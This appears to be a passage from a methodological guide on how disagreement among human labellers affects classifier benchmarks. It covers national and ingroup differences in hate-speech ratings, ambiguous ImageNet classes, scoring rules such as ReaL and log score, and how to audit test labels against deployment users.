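In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), the largest crossed study here, Davani, Díaz and colleagues had 4,309 people from 21 countries rate how offensive English comments were on a five-point scale. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each comment. Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. They were highest in the Arab countries and Latin America, and lowest in Oceania and in the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam.

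But differences between individuals explained far more of the variance in ratings (39.5%) than differences between countries (2.9%) or regions (0.7%). Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, had reached the conclusion in their title from 18,125 ratings by crowd workers in 50 countries.

Even a small national share of the variance can matter for a test set, because averaging ratings from one country shrinks individual differences but not national ones. If 11 people from one country rate every comment, the individual part of the variance falls from 39.5 to 3.6, which equals the part from country and region together. With 100 people, the individual part falls to 0.4.

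Comparing individual labellers can hide differences between groups. Cai and Zafarani (2025), in *Seeing Hate Differently*, reanalysed CREHate person by person and found that Singaporeans agreed with one another less often than they agreed with Americans. This can happen even when two countries differ a lot. Suppose 60% of labellers in one country and 90% in another would call a post hateful. Two labellers from the first country would agree 52% of the time, while one from each country would agree 58% of the time, because labellers in the second country are less divided.

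A better measure compares the disagreement between the groups with the average of the disagreement within each. Let p be the share of group 1 that would call a given post hateful, and r the share of group 2. Two random members of group 1 disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two members of group 2 with probability 2r(1 − r), and one member of each with probability p(1 − r) + r(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the last leaves (p − r)². Averaged over all posts, this gives

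disagreement between groups − average disagreement within groups = average of (p − r)²

In the example, two people from different groups disagree 42% of the time. Two people from the same group disagree 48% of the time in one group and 18% in the other, an average of 33%. The difference between 42% and 33% is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between 60% and 90%.

In other studies, whether demographic effects appear depends on the analysis. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), compared ratings of the same comments and found that Black raters gave higher offensiveness scores than other groups and that people over 60 gave higher scores than middle-aged people. Education made no significant difference. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed these data and a second collection using a model that also included features of the text, such as slurs and complex words. No characteristic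 of the labellers remained significant on its own in either collection. Some effects may cancel out in such an analysis. For example, older raters gave lower scores than younger ones among strong conservatives, but higher scores among strong liberals.

Saakyan and colleagues used the same method on all eight of their datasets to test whether a labeller's cultural zone (a grouping of countries based on surveys of values) helped to predict ratings when the model already accounted for the items, the individual labellers and their demographics. It helped in six of the eight, but reduced the unexplained variation between labellers by only about 5% on average. In CREHate, the reduction was 1.1%. Without demographics in the model, it was 0.4%, which could be due to chance.

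This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that the countries agreed with each other significantly less than random panels did. One reason may be that shuffling individual labels ignores who gave them. Each person labelled about 37 posts, and a strict labeller is strict on most of them, so a country can look unusual because of the people who happened to take part. The zones are also broader than countries, and one zone includes Australia, Britain and the United States.

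The two analyses also measure different things. In Saakyan and colleagues' model, a zone can raise or lower all ratings by the same amount. Suppose two countries each label 40% of posts as hate but choose different posts. The model would show no difference between them, although a classifier that perfectly reproduced one country's labels could have an error rate of up to 80% when tested against the other's. A weak average effect of country therefore doesn't show that the countries disagree on few items.

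Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four groups by their values and counted the items that only one group would probably consider unsafe. These made up about 10% of items in most datasets, including 174 of 1,562 in CREHate. But the rule was lenient, because it required an estimated probability of only 0.5 that the groups' majorities really differ. That probability is already about 0.69 if two of three raters in one group call an item unsafe and all eight in another call it safe. When Saakyan and colleagues required 0.7, the share fell to about 3%.

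### Labels from the people a post targets

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) divided labellers by whether they belonged to the group a post was about, rather than by country. They took posts written by a language model about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women, and added invented replies to some. This gave 6,822 items. Three members of the group (the ingroup) and three other people (the outgroup) rated each item. All the labellers lived in the United States.

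The ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of items. Outgroup labellers were more often the stricter group, especially on posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. They were more lenient on posts about Asian people, so no single adjustment would turn one set of labels into the other. Some of the 27.5% must come from the small panels. In CREHate, random panels of five disagreed on about 19% of posts, so two ingroup panels of three might also disagree often. Splitting a larger ingroup panel in half would measure how often this happens.

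Suvarna and colleagues used the ingroup labels as the official ones. Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring toxic comments, agreed with them on 58.6% of the test items. About 60% of the whole collection is non-toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would do about as well. They then trained the same small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy by ingroup labels |
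|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

Training on outgroup labels closed most of the gap, adding 8.0 points, probably because the model learned the task and the style of the posts. Switching to ingroup labels added another 2.9. The test set has 669 items, so each figure has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, and the last two rows differ by about two items. A difference in this direction is expected if labellers matter, but establishing its size would require a larger test. Scoring all four models against the outgroup labels too would show whether the ingroup-trained model loses its lead, as it should if the models learned different labelling rules.

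Members of the same community can disagree about labels. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied slurs that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves. Black, LGBTQ+ and women labellers each judged 100 posts containing a slur used against their own group. Across all the questions about a post, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Each slur had only six to nine labellers, who came from professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that these labellers represent their communities.

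The labellers also said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that they did not. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective API's score for the post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 if the author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 if not, although the posts, labellers and scores were the same. A test set that doesn't identify who wrote each post can therefore make such a tool look much better or worse, depending on who the labellers imagine wrote it.

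### Posed and perceived expressions

A similar choice arises with JAFFE, a collection of just over 200 photos in which ten Japanese women posed six emotions and a neutral face. Lyons (2021) recounts in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* that 60 Japanese women rated how strongly each photo showed each of the six emotions. The emotion with the highest average rating matched the pose for 81% of the photos, but for only 25% of the fear photos. With only about 30 fear photos, that isn't clearly better than the 17% expected from guessing. The raters saw 31% of the fear photos mainly as surprise, 28% as disgust and 16% as sadness.

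If the official label is the intended pose, a classifier that exactly reproduced the raters' perception would have an error rate of 19% overall and 75% on the fear photos. If the official label is the raters' perception, its error rate would be 0%. For a classifier that always recovered the intended pose, these error rates would be reversed. An app that helps actors practise expressions should probably use viewers' perception as the label, while a study of how people try to show fear might need the pose.

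In an early comparison, the computer scientist Zhengyou Zhang trained a neural network on the pose labels, found that it matched the poses more often than the raters did, and concluded that it had exceeded human performance. Lyons calls this conclusion misleading because the network had learned from the poses, while nobody had told the raters which expressions the women intended. The training data also included other photos of the same women, and a later study found that accuracy was significantly lower on new faces.

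The posers and raters were all Japanese, so the result for fear doesn't show a difference between countries. Testing for one requires showing the same photos to people elsewhere. In a later study that did this, 82% of Japanese participants but only 34% of Americans saw anger in one photo of posed anger. For one photo of posed disgust, the figures were 66% and 18%. Lyons chose these two photos as illustrations, so the average gap may be much smaller.

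### Running the check

A tester who suspects a difference between countries or communities can proceed as follows:

1. Draw items from every place where the model will be used, and record where each came from.
2. Have at least five people from each group label every item, with the same instructions and language, and keep each person's labels under an anonymous code.
3. Tabulate disagreement within and between groups, and use the formula above to estimate how far their opinions differ.
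4. Fit a model with terms for the item, the labeller, the group, and the combination of group and item.
5. Score the classifier against each group's labels, and report the difference with an interval.

The combination of group and item in step 4 detects when two groups are equally strict but object to different things. A tester who can't do that analysis can sort the items by the gap between the groups' shares and read the ones with the largest gaps. With five labellers in each group, some large gaps will be due to chance, so it helps to collect a few more labels for those items before interpreting them.

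For step 5, suppose two groups label 1,000 posts and their majority labels differ on 200. If the classifier sides with group 1 on 120 of these and with group 2 on 80, its error rate is 4 points higher by group 2's labels. When x and y are the two counts and n is the number of posts, the standard error of the difference is

√(x + y − (x − y)²/n) / n

which here is 1.4 points, for a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. This interval allows for chance in the choice of posts but not in the choice of people. To include both, the tester can repeatedly draw new samples of posts and of labellers from the data, with replacement, and recompute the difference each time.

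The choice of labellers often matters more than their country. In Davani and colleagues' figures, average strictness varies about as much between random groups of ten people as it does between countries. Ten people from Singapore therefore can't represent Singapore, however many posts they label. The seven people who relabelled ImageNet for ReImageNet had European backgrounds, so their labels can't show how people elsewhere would name the same objects.

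A larger sample may still not represent its country. Chinese participants gave by far the lowest ratings in Davani and colleagues' study, but two-thirds of the 176 were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country. They warn that the result may reflect this particular pool, and they checked that their regional findings held without it. In CREHate, the American and Singaporean labellers each came from a platform used for no other country, so any habit of the people on those platforms would look like a national trait. The same caution about how labellers were recruited applies when comparing experts with crowd workers.

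Asking a language model to answer as a labeller from another country is a poor substitute for finding one. When Cai and Zafarani told Llama 2, an older model, about a CREHate labeller's background, its accuracy in predicting that person's labels fell from 57.2% to 56.8%. Showing it some of the person's earlier labels raised its accuracy to 61.5%. Saakyan and colleagues found that neither prompted nor specially trained models could reliably predict how the four cultural groups would judge an item. Trained models were somewhat better at identifying items on which the groups would disagree, with an F1 score of about 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every item. That might save some labelling, but people still have to supply the labels.

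### Whose labels should count

If the groups differ, someone has to choose whose labels to use as the deployment labels. The natural choice is the users' labels, but it is easy to get this wrong by accident. Davani and colleagues found that Perspective API's scores best matched majority ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, although they assume that most websites using the English version are North American. For a filter that hides posts from one person's feed, that person's labels are clearly the right ones.

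Users' labels are harder to defend when one decision applies to everyone. If 3% of a forum's members belong to a minority, their views will rarely affect the majority label, even for posts about them. Suvarna and colleagues argue for using the targeted group's labels instead. They asked whether a post would be toxic to that group, so outgroup labellers had to guess at a reaction that ingroup labellers could report. Strict outgroup labels can also lead a moderation tool to delete the conversations of the people those labels are meant to protect.

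Chance and colleagues accept that ingroup views are necessary but object to treating them as a gold standard. When agreement within a group is as low as they found, the label depends heavily on which six members answered. A vote among them can also override the views of a minority within the minority group. Some posts target two groups at once, or set one against another, so the site would still have to decide whose labels count.

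A written policy avoids some of these problems. Users can read it in advance and appeal against a decision, and labellers who break it are clearly mistaken. But it reflects the views of whoever wrote it, and it reduces differences between labellers without eliminating them. Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of extremely offensive language, and the regional differences were smaller among those raters but still significant. For a doctoral thesis, Korre had people label posts under the hate speech laws of three countries and found that even interpreting a law can be subjective.

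If a site removes posts under published rules, those rules are probably the best basis for the official labels, because moderators will have to justify each removal by them. The site can ask members of the targeted groups to help write the rules and to label a share of the test items. It should then publish the classifier's error rate against the official labels alongside its error rates against users' and targeted groups' labels on the same items. If the error rate is 8% against the official labels and 20% against the targeted groups' labels, the rules may need changing more than the classifier does.

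## Scoring items from ambiguous or overlapping classes

ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", meaning a notebook computer. Its classes come from WordNet, a database of English words, which defines a laptop as a portable computer that fits on your lap and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". The test accepts only one answer per photo, so a model that answers "notebook" for a photo labelled "laptop" is counted as wrong, though few users would call that a mistake.

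### Three kinds of ambiguity

An item can lack a single right label for three reasons:

- It fits several classes. A photo of a cup on a saucer shows both objects.
- Two classes mean the same thing, like "laptop" and "notebook", or "jug" and "pitcher".
- It is too unclear to settle. A blurred photo may show either a cup or a bowl.

To find out why people chose different labels, a tester can ask them to explain their choices. They may point at different objects, agree that both labels fit the same object, or say they would need a better photo. Tea bowls are a different problem because the photo is clear and the two teams differ only in where they put the boundary between cups and bowls.

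Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on ImageNet's training photos for two pairs of overlapping classes.

| Official label | OpenCLIP gives the official label | OpenCLIP gives the overlapping class | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% (notebook) | 19.6% |
| Notebook | 65.8% | 17.2% (laptop) | 17.0% |
| Tabby | 76.4% | 8.5% (tiger cat) | 15.1% |
| Tiger cat | 6.9% | 57.2% (tabby) | 35.9% |

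OpenCLIP's accuracy on the laptop photos would rise from 35.8% to 80.4% if "notebook" also counted as correct. Most of the remaining answers probably name something else in the photo, such as a desk or a monitor.

The "tiger cat" class overlaps with "tabby" and includes photos of other animals. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat and a tabby as one with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black, but most dictionaries treat tiger cats as a kind of tabby. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the photos as tigers. Most of these are probably mislabelled tigers, since OpenCLIP recognised 99.2% of the photos in the tiger class. Other photos show small South American wild cats, which people also call tiger cats. Merging the class with "tabby" would raise OpenCLIP's accuracy on it from 6.9% to 64.1% but would still count correct tiger predictions as errors.

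Kisel and colleagues found 151 classes with such problems. On the validation set, OpenCLIP was right on 73.5% of the photos in these classes and 86.6% of the rest. They had searched among classes on which another model did badly, so part of the gap comes from how they chose the classes.

In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts check 269 classes of wild animals and 13,450 photos from ImageNet. The experts judged that 11.9% of the classes overlapped with another, as "meerkat" does with "mongoose". They also found that 4.5% of the photos showed more than one kind of animal and 2.2% were too blurred to identify.

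### "Does it contain a cup?" or "Which is it?"

Labellers who agree about what a photo shows can still label it differently if they answer different questions. Someone may say yes when asked whether a photo of a tea bowl contains a cup, and also when asked whether it contains a bowl. If one team answers only the question about cups and another only the question about bowls, the first may label the photo "cup" and the second "bowl".

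ImageNet's workers only had to confirm that a photo showed the class used in the web search that found it. To test the effect of this, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, used ten models to collect possible labels for 10,000 validation photos and asked workers about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the photos, workers accepted another label at least as often as the official one. Even when a photo showed one object, they often accepted as many as ten classes for it.

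New workers then saw the most widely accepted labels side by side, picked one for each object, and said which object was the main one. They chose far fewer labels when they could see the alternatives. A person who doesn't know ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds will accept almost any terrier name shown by itself, so the official label depends heavily on what the search engine returned.

More than a fifth of the photos showed objects from several classes. For 650 of these 2,156 photos, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the official label. In one photo labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, the soldier's uniform is more prominent.

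### How a selection threshold changes a test set

The share of workers who confirm a photo's label, called the selection frequency, also determines which photos enter a test set. A high threshold for this share keeps photos that almost everyone recognises, and lowering it makes the test harder by letting in more photos with doubtful labels.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, known as ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The three versions use different selection rules, and each has ten photos per class. The accuracies below are for ResNet-50, which scores about 76% on the original validation set, as given in *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022).

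| Photos chosen for ImageNetV2 | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Selection frequencies matched to the original photos | 63.3% |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 72.7% |
| Highest selection frequencies | 78.1% |

The matched version was meant to be as hard as the original, but models' accuracy on it was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models failed to generalize to slightly harder photos. They found no sign that researchers had tuned their models to the original test set.

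Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the way the new photos were matched to the originals on selection frequency. Recht and colleagues had estimated each photo's selection frequency from about ten workers. If nine of ten accepted a photo, the share of all people who would accept it might be 90%, or it might be only 75%. The new candidates came from an unscreened pool with more doubtful photos than the original set, which had already been screened once, so more of their high scores were due to chance.

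To check this, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photo. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photos and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first study, the new photos had scored slightly higher, at 73% against 71%. Reweighting the new photos to match the remeasured frequencies cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 judgements leave some noise, and correcting for it reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

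The rest may come from a real difference between the photos, a change in the labelling rule, or both. If workers' idea of a class shifted over the years, the original photos were accepted under both the old and new ideas, but the ImageNetV2 photos only under the new one. Engstrom and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of such a shift without knowing more about how workers judged the photos each time.

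Harder photos can still be answerable. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested five trained people on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, using labels that allow for several objects in a photo. On the 590 classes of objects, human accuracy was 4 points higher than the best 2020 model's on ImageNet and 11 points higher on ImageNetV2. The new photos seem to have lowered the models' accuracy more than that of careful people.

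Nobody screens the photos that a shop's staff take, so a test set limited to photos that most workers recognised will probably understate the shop's error rate.

### Ten photos and five scoring rules

Suppose the second-hand shop tests a model on ten photos, using seven classes: cup, saucer, bowl, plate, teapot, jug and pitcher. For each photo, a checker lists every label that seems acceptable, and ten people vote for the best label.

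| | Photo shows | Official label | Checker accepts | Votes | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup | cup | cup | cup 10 | cup |
| 2 | Bowl | bowl | bowl | bowl 10 | bowl |
| 3 | Teapot | teapot | teapot | teapot 10 | teapot |
| 4 | Plate | plate | plate | plate 10 | bowl |
| 5 | Plate | bowl | plate | plate 10 | bowl |
| 6 | Cup on a saucer | saucer | cup, saucer | cup 7, saucer 3 | cup |
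| 7 | Teapot beside a cup | cup | teapot, cup | teapot 8, cup 2 | teapot |
| 8 | Jug | jug | jug, pitcher | jug 6, pitcher 4 | pitcher |
| 9 | Jug | pitcher | jug, pitcher | jug 6, pitcher 4 | pitcher |
| 10 | Blurred cup or bowl | cup | cup, bowl | cup 5, bowl 5 | bowl |

The model's answers stay the same, but its error rate depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Photos counted as errors | Error rate |
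|---|---|---|
| One official label | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 50% |
| Official label, with jug and pitcher merged | 4, 6, 7, 10 | 40% |
| Any label the checker accepts | 4, 5 | 20% |
| All the votes | 4 and 5 in full, 6 to 10 in part | 42% |
| Official label, leaving out photo 10 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 44% |

The model makes five errors when scored against the official labels, but only the one on photo 4 is clearly the model's mistake. This scoring also misses a mistake on photo 5, where the model and the label are both wrong.

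### Accepting any valid label

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version of this rule, ReaL ("reassessed labels") accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any of a photo's labels. Six models suggested labels for the ImageNet validation photos. If all six agreed with a photo's official label, the photo kept that label. For the other 24,889 photos, five people judged whether each suggested label was present, and a statistical model combined their answers. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photos. The remaining 3,163 photos got no label and were excluded from the test.

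| | Original labels | ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.36% | 62.88% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |

Under the new labels, Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L almost disappears, and both models match the new labels more often than the original labels do. BiT-L was one of the six models that suggested labels and Noisy Student wasn't, which may have helped BiT-L a little. An unusual but correct answer from Noisy Student would count as correct only if one of the six had also suggested it.

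A model also scores higher against the official labels if it correctly guesses which of several objects the labellers had in mind. More than three-quarters of the photos labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the valid labels would give the official one for 29.9% of the photos in this class. Noisy Student gave it for 71.1%.

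One possible explanation is that the computer is the main subject of most of these photos. But Tsipras and colleagues found that models also matched the official label more often than random choice would on photos where people thought that label named the wrong main object, so the models had apparently learned something about how ImageNet's photos were collected. Tsipras and colleagues also found that models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on photos with several objects, and that the gap almost vanished when any valid label counted as correct.

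That doesn't show that the two kinds of photo are equally hard, because accepting more answers makes guessing easier. A program that chose at random among the shop's seven classes would be right on 14% of the ten photos by the official labels and 21% by the checker's. On photo 10, a model that can't tell cups from bowls is right if it picks either one. Kisel and colleagues show a photo of a computer mouse with objects from at least 11 other ImageNet classes, so at least 12 answers would count as correct.

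The rule can also hide the difference that matters most to a buyer. If the crockery test accepted both "cup" and "bowl" for the 60 tea bowls, the original classifier would have an error rate of 4%. So would a classifier that called every tea bowl a cup, although this second classifier's error rate in the shop would be 10%. A checker should accept two labels only if the users would accept both.

Several studies have tried stricter measures. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports ReaL accuracy and the share of a photo's valid labels that the model finds anywhere in the picture. Volkov and colleagues, who call any-label scoring "permissive", cropped the validation photos so that each crop contained exactly one marked object. EVA-02 scored higher than the largest SigLIP model on whole photos (91.4% to 89.0%) but lower on the crops (77.8% to 78.9%). But cropping also removes the surroundings,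 which may hurt a model trained on whole ImageNet photos more than one trained on varied web pictures.

Scores that count any valid label as correct aren't comparable with single-label scores from another test set. Volkov and colleagues looked at photos on which two very different models gave the same answer. That answer was scored as wrong for 4.7% of such photos in ImageNet and 11.2% in ImageNetV2. From these rates, they estimated that at least 436 ImageNetV2 photos have wrong labels. But any valid label counted in ImageNet, while ImageNetV2 has only one label per photo. Some of the 436 may therefore be correctly labelled photos in which both models named a second object.

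### Merging classes

Merging "jug" and "pitcher" removes the error on photo 8 without losing a distinction the shop cares about. It doesn't help with photos 6 and 7, because a cup isn't a saucer or a teapot. Merging is less suitable when one class is a special case of the other. For example, a zoo that merged "meerkat" with "mongoose" could no longer tell whether its classifier recognises meerkats.

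Testers should decide which classes to merge from their meanings, before looking at the model's errors. Merging can never raise a model's error rate, so merging every pair the model confuses could make almost any classifier look good. Merging also hides changes in usage. "Laptop" and "notebook" used to mean different types of computer, and a museum cataloguing old machines might still want to separate them.

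### Scoring against all the votes

A tester can keep all the votes instead of choosing one label, and count each answer's error as the share of people who disagree with it. Photo 6 adds 0.3 of an error because three of the ten people chose "saucer". Photos 4 and 5 add one error each, and photos 7 to 10 add 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 4.2 errors on ten photos, or 42%. A model that always gives the most popular answer would have the lowest possible error rate, 18%.

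This wastes information if the model gives a probability for each class. A common alternative is the log score:

log score = −Σ p(k) ln q(k)

Here p(k) is the share of people who chose class k, q(k) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all classes. Lower scores are better. For photo 10, a model that gives "cup" and "bowl" 50% each scores 0.69, the best possible score. A model that gives "bowl" 99% and "cup" 1% scores 2.31.

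CIFAR-10H, released with *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), makes such scoring possible. It has about 50 votes for each of 10,000 small photos in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. The most popular answer differs from the official label on only 0.8% of the photos, so using it in place of the official label would change an error rate by at most about 0.8 percentage points.

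The votes can still reveal large differences between models. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained one network on the majority label of each CIFAR-10H photo and another on the full distribution of votes. The networks had similar accuracy on unseen photos (85.7% and 86.9%), but their log scores were 0.73 and 0.51. The first network was also overconfident. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 points on average, compared with 2 points for the second.

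The same pool of people supplied both networks' training labels and the votes used to score them, so a good log score shows only that a network predicts this pool well. The votes also don't show why people disagreed. A 7–3 split could arise because the photo shows a cup on a saucer, because people use two words for a jug, or because the photo is blurred. Letting people mark an item "unclear", note their reason or choose several labels would separate these cases.

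### Leaving out unclear items

Leaving out photo 10 avoids penalising the model for a question nobody can answer. Such photos can make up a large part of an ImageNet class. The expert who checked the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found 30% of the "mink" photos too unclear to classify, some because the animal was too far away.

But the shop's staff will also take blurred photos, and the classifier will still label them. If a tester leaves out a share e of the items and measures an error rate E on the rest, the error rate on all items must lie between (1 − e)E and (1 − e)E + e. For the ten photos, e is 10% and E is 44%, so the range is 40% to 50%. The error rate is 50% if the classifier is wrong on the photo left out.

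Exclusion can have a much larger effect on a test made of difficult photos. *Hard or Mislabeled?* took 5,735 ImageNet validation photos that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. Another 36 models were right on 22% of them. Two separate relabellings agreed that 444 of the photos showed only the labelled class, and the same 36 models were right on 44% of those. The 5,291 photos left out include mislabelled photos and photos with several objects, but probably also some clear photos that the relabellers got wrong.

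### Lenient and strict scoring on photos that models get wrong

Benchmark makers often collect hard photos by keeping those that existing models fail on. This also collects bad labels, because a model that recognises a mislabelled object is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, published in November 2026, measured the effect on the ImageNet validation set, using ReImageNet's labels as the truth. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, but the share was 61% among the photos on which all 66 classifiers were marked wrong. Selecting only those photos kept roughly a fifth of the mislabelled photos and fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

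Another 26% of the surviving images had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that none of the models recognised, which is the kind of photo that makers of a hard test want.

The same happens with questions about pictures. In VQA v2, the official answer to each question is the most common of ten people's answers. Fewer than half of the ten gave that answer for 19% of the questions overall, compared with 66% of the questions that all six tested models got wrong.

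The study then corrected the answers for ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made by such a filter, in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts the new labels as well as the original one, while strict scoring accepts only the new labels. In the ten-photo example, lenient scoring gives an error rate of 10% and strict scoring 20%. The rates differ because lenient scoring still accepts photo 5's original label, "bowl", which is wrong.

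| Photos and scoring rule | Best model's accuracy, original → corrected | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of 598 from all sources, lenient | not given | +10.5 |
| ImageNet photos, lenient | 62.5% → 70.5% | +8.0 |
| ImageNet photos with at least one valid class, strict | 64.3% → 65.3% | +1.0 |

Lenient scoring can only raise a model's accuracy, because it still accepts every answer that was accepted before. Under strict scoring, 26% of the best model's former errors counted as correct, which added about 9 points to its accuracy. It also lost about 8 points, because in 13% of its former successes it had matched a wrong label by naming a class that wasn't in the photo. The net change of 1.0 point could be due to chance.

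The two ImageNet rows give the fairer comparison, because the 10.5-point and 1.0-point gains come from different photos. The 598-photo sample also includes sketches and other images that no one had fully relabelled. Its extra labels came from two AI models and counted only when both output the same class.

Strict scoring is closer to what users want than lenient scoring, which excuses the original labellers' mistakes. Users wouldn't accept an answer that names something absent from the photo. But strict scoring depends on the new labels being complete. ReImageNet's labellers marked only objects that stood out at first sight, so a model that correctly names a small object in the background loses credit.

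The choice of scoring rule mattered less for comparing models. Under strict scoring, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. A buyer choosing among them could use either rule, but the choice matters to someone who needs to know how often a model fails.

### Relabelling efforts disagree with one another

All of these rules except using the official label depend on new labels, which are also uncertain. Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier relabellings of ImageNet. Of the validation photos, 57.2% had been reviewed more than once, and every project that reviewed them gave identical labels for about 58% of those, or 33% of all validation photos. The original label was correct for nearly 94% of the photos the projects agreed on.

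Some of the disagreement comes from different instructions. Tsipras and colleagues told workers to pick one label per object, while Beyer and colleagues' raters could accept several. The first group might therefore label a photo of one computer "laptop" and the second label it both "laptop" and "notebook", although everyone sees the same thing.

Projects also differ in how many objects they list. The share of photos with more than one label ranges from 11.0% to 21.6% in the four earlier projects and is 33.3% in ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues' labellers at first marked everything they could find, including objects a few dozen pixels wide, but stopped because the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Any-label scoring accepts more answers when the lists are longer, so the same model can gain more from one relabelling than from another even if both label the photos correctly.

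Relabellers agree more often on the simpler question of whether the original label is acceptable. ReaL and ReImageNet match on this for 86% of the photos. The original label is wrong for 15.7% of photos under ReaL and 11.1% under ReImageNet, but these shares rise to 69% and 61% among the photos that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Selecting photos that every classifier gets wrong therefore collects bad labels, whichever relabelling is used.

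## Relabelling a sample to compare a benchmark with deployment

A buyer can find out how many official labels their users would reject without relabelling a whole test set, as the ImageNet projects did. A few hundred items are enough for a usable estimate if the buyer picks them at random and the labellers can't see the existing labels. The full audit has six steps:

1. Write down whose label counts and which rule those people should follow.
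2. Draw a random sample of test items, with extra items from rare classes.
3. Hide the official labels and all model outputs from the labellers.
4. Have several deployment labellers label each item.
5. Have the original pool, or people recruited and instructed in the same way, label the same items again.
6. Tabulate the official labels against the deployment labels by class, and compare the changes with those the original pool made.

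### Setting the rule and drawing the sample

An auditor has to decide what counts as a labelling error before relabelling, because that rule can greatly change the result. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four collections of photos in which the labels are boxes drawn around objects. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes, they found 22,710 visible objects without a box, equal to 57% of the number originally labelled. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels high and with at least 80% support from the labellers, the number fell to 961, or 2.4%. The broader count also included objects in areas that KITTI's makers had deliberately marked "don't care". Whether a tiny, distant car without a box is an error depends on what the detector is for, and an auditor who decides this only at the end can choose from a wide range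 of results.

The precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the test set. If users reject 12% of the labels in a sample of 400, the margin of error is about 3 points either way. Halving that margin takes a sample of 1,600. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) took a random tenth of each of 12 Icelandic language benchmarks, up to 250 items, and had three people judge whether each item was valid. That gave good samples of the large benchmarks but only 20 items from the smallest, where the 95% interval for Krippendorff's alpha ran from 0.14 to 1. Checking all 200 items in that benchmark would have taken less work than checking one of the large samples.

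A simple random sample may contain too few items from a rare class. Suppose 5% of a test set's photos have the official label "teapot". A sample of 400 would contain about 20 of them. The auditor can instead draw 100 teapots and 300 other photos, then weight the results by how common each group is in the test set. If the users reject 30 of the 100 teapot labels and 24 of the other 300, the share for the whole test set is

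0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 8% = 9.1%

Without the weights, the 54 rejected labels would suggest 13.5%.

### Why labellers shouldn't see the existing labels

People tend to accept a suggested label when they are unsure. Penquitt and colleagues showed their labellers a proposed class for each object, then collected a small set of labels without proposals to measure the effect. In Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photos, and among the kitchen objects in COCO, another such collection, labellers chose the proposed class more often when they could see it. The effect was weak or absent in KITTI.

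People are most likely to accept a suggested label when two labels are plausible, and these are the items that matter most in an audit. Staff who see the official label "cup" on a tea bowl may accept it, which makes the share of disputed labels look too small. If they see the classifier's answer instead, they may adopt it, which makes the classifier look better than it is. Staff should therefore see only the item and the full list of classes, with a "can't tell" option.

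### Why the original pool should label the sample again

Suppose the second-hand shop audits a new crockery test set by drawing 400 photos, half labelled "cup" and half "bowl". Its staff's labels differ from the official ones on 48 photos, or 12%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 15%. This percentage estimates the disputed share q, which limits how far the measured error can be from the deployment error.

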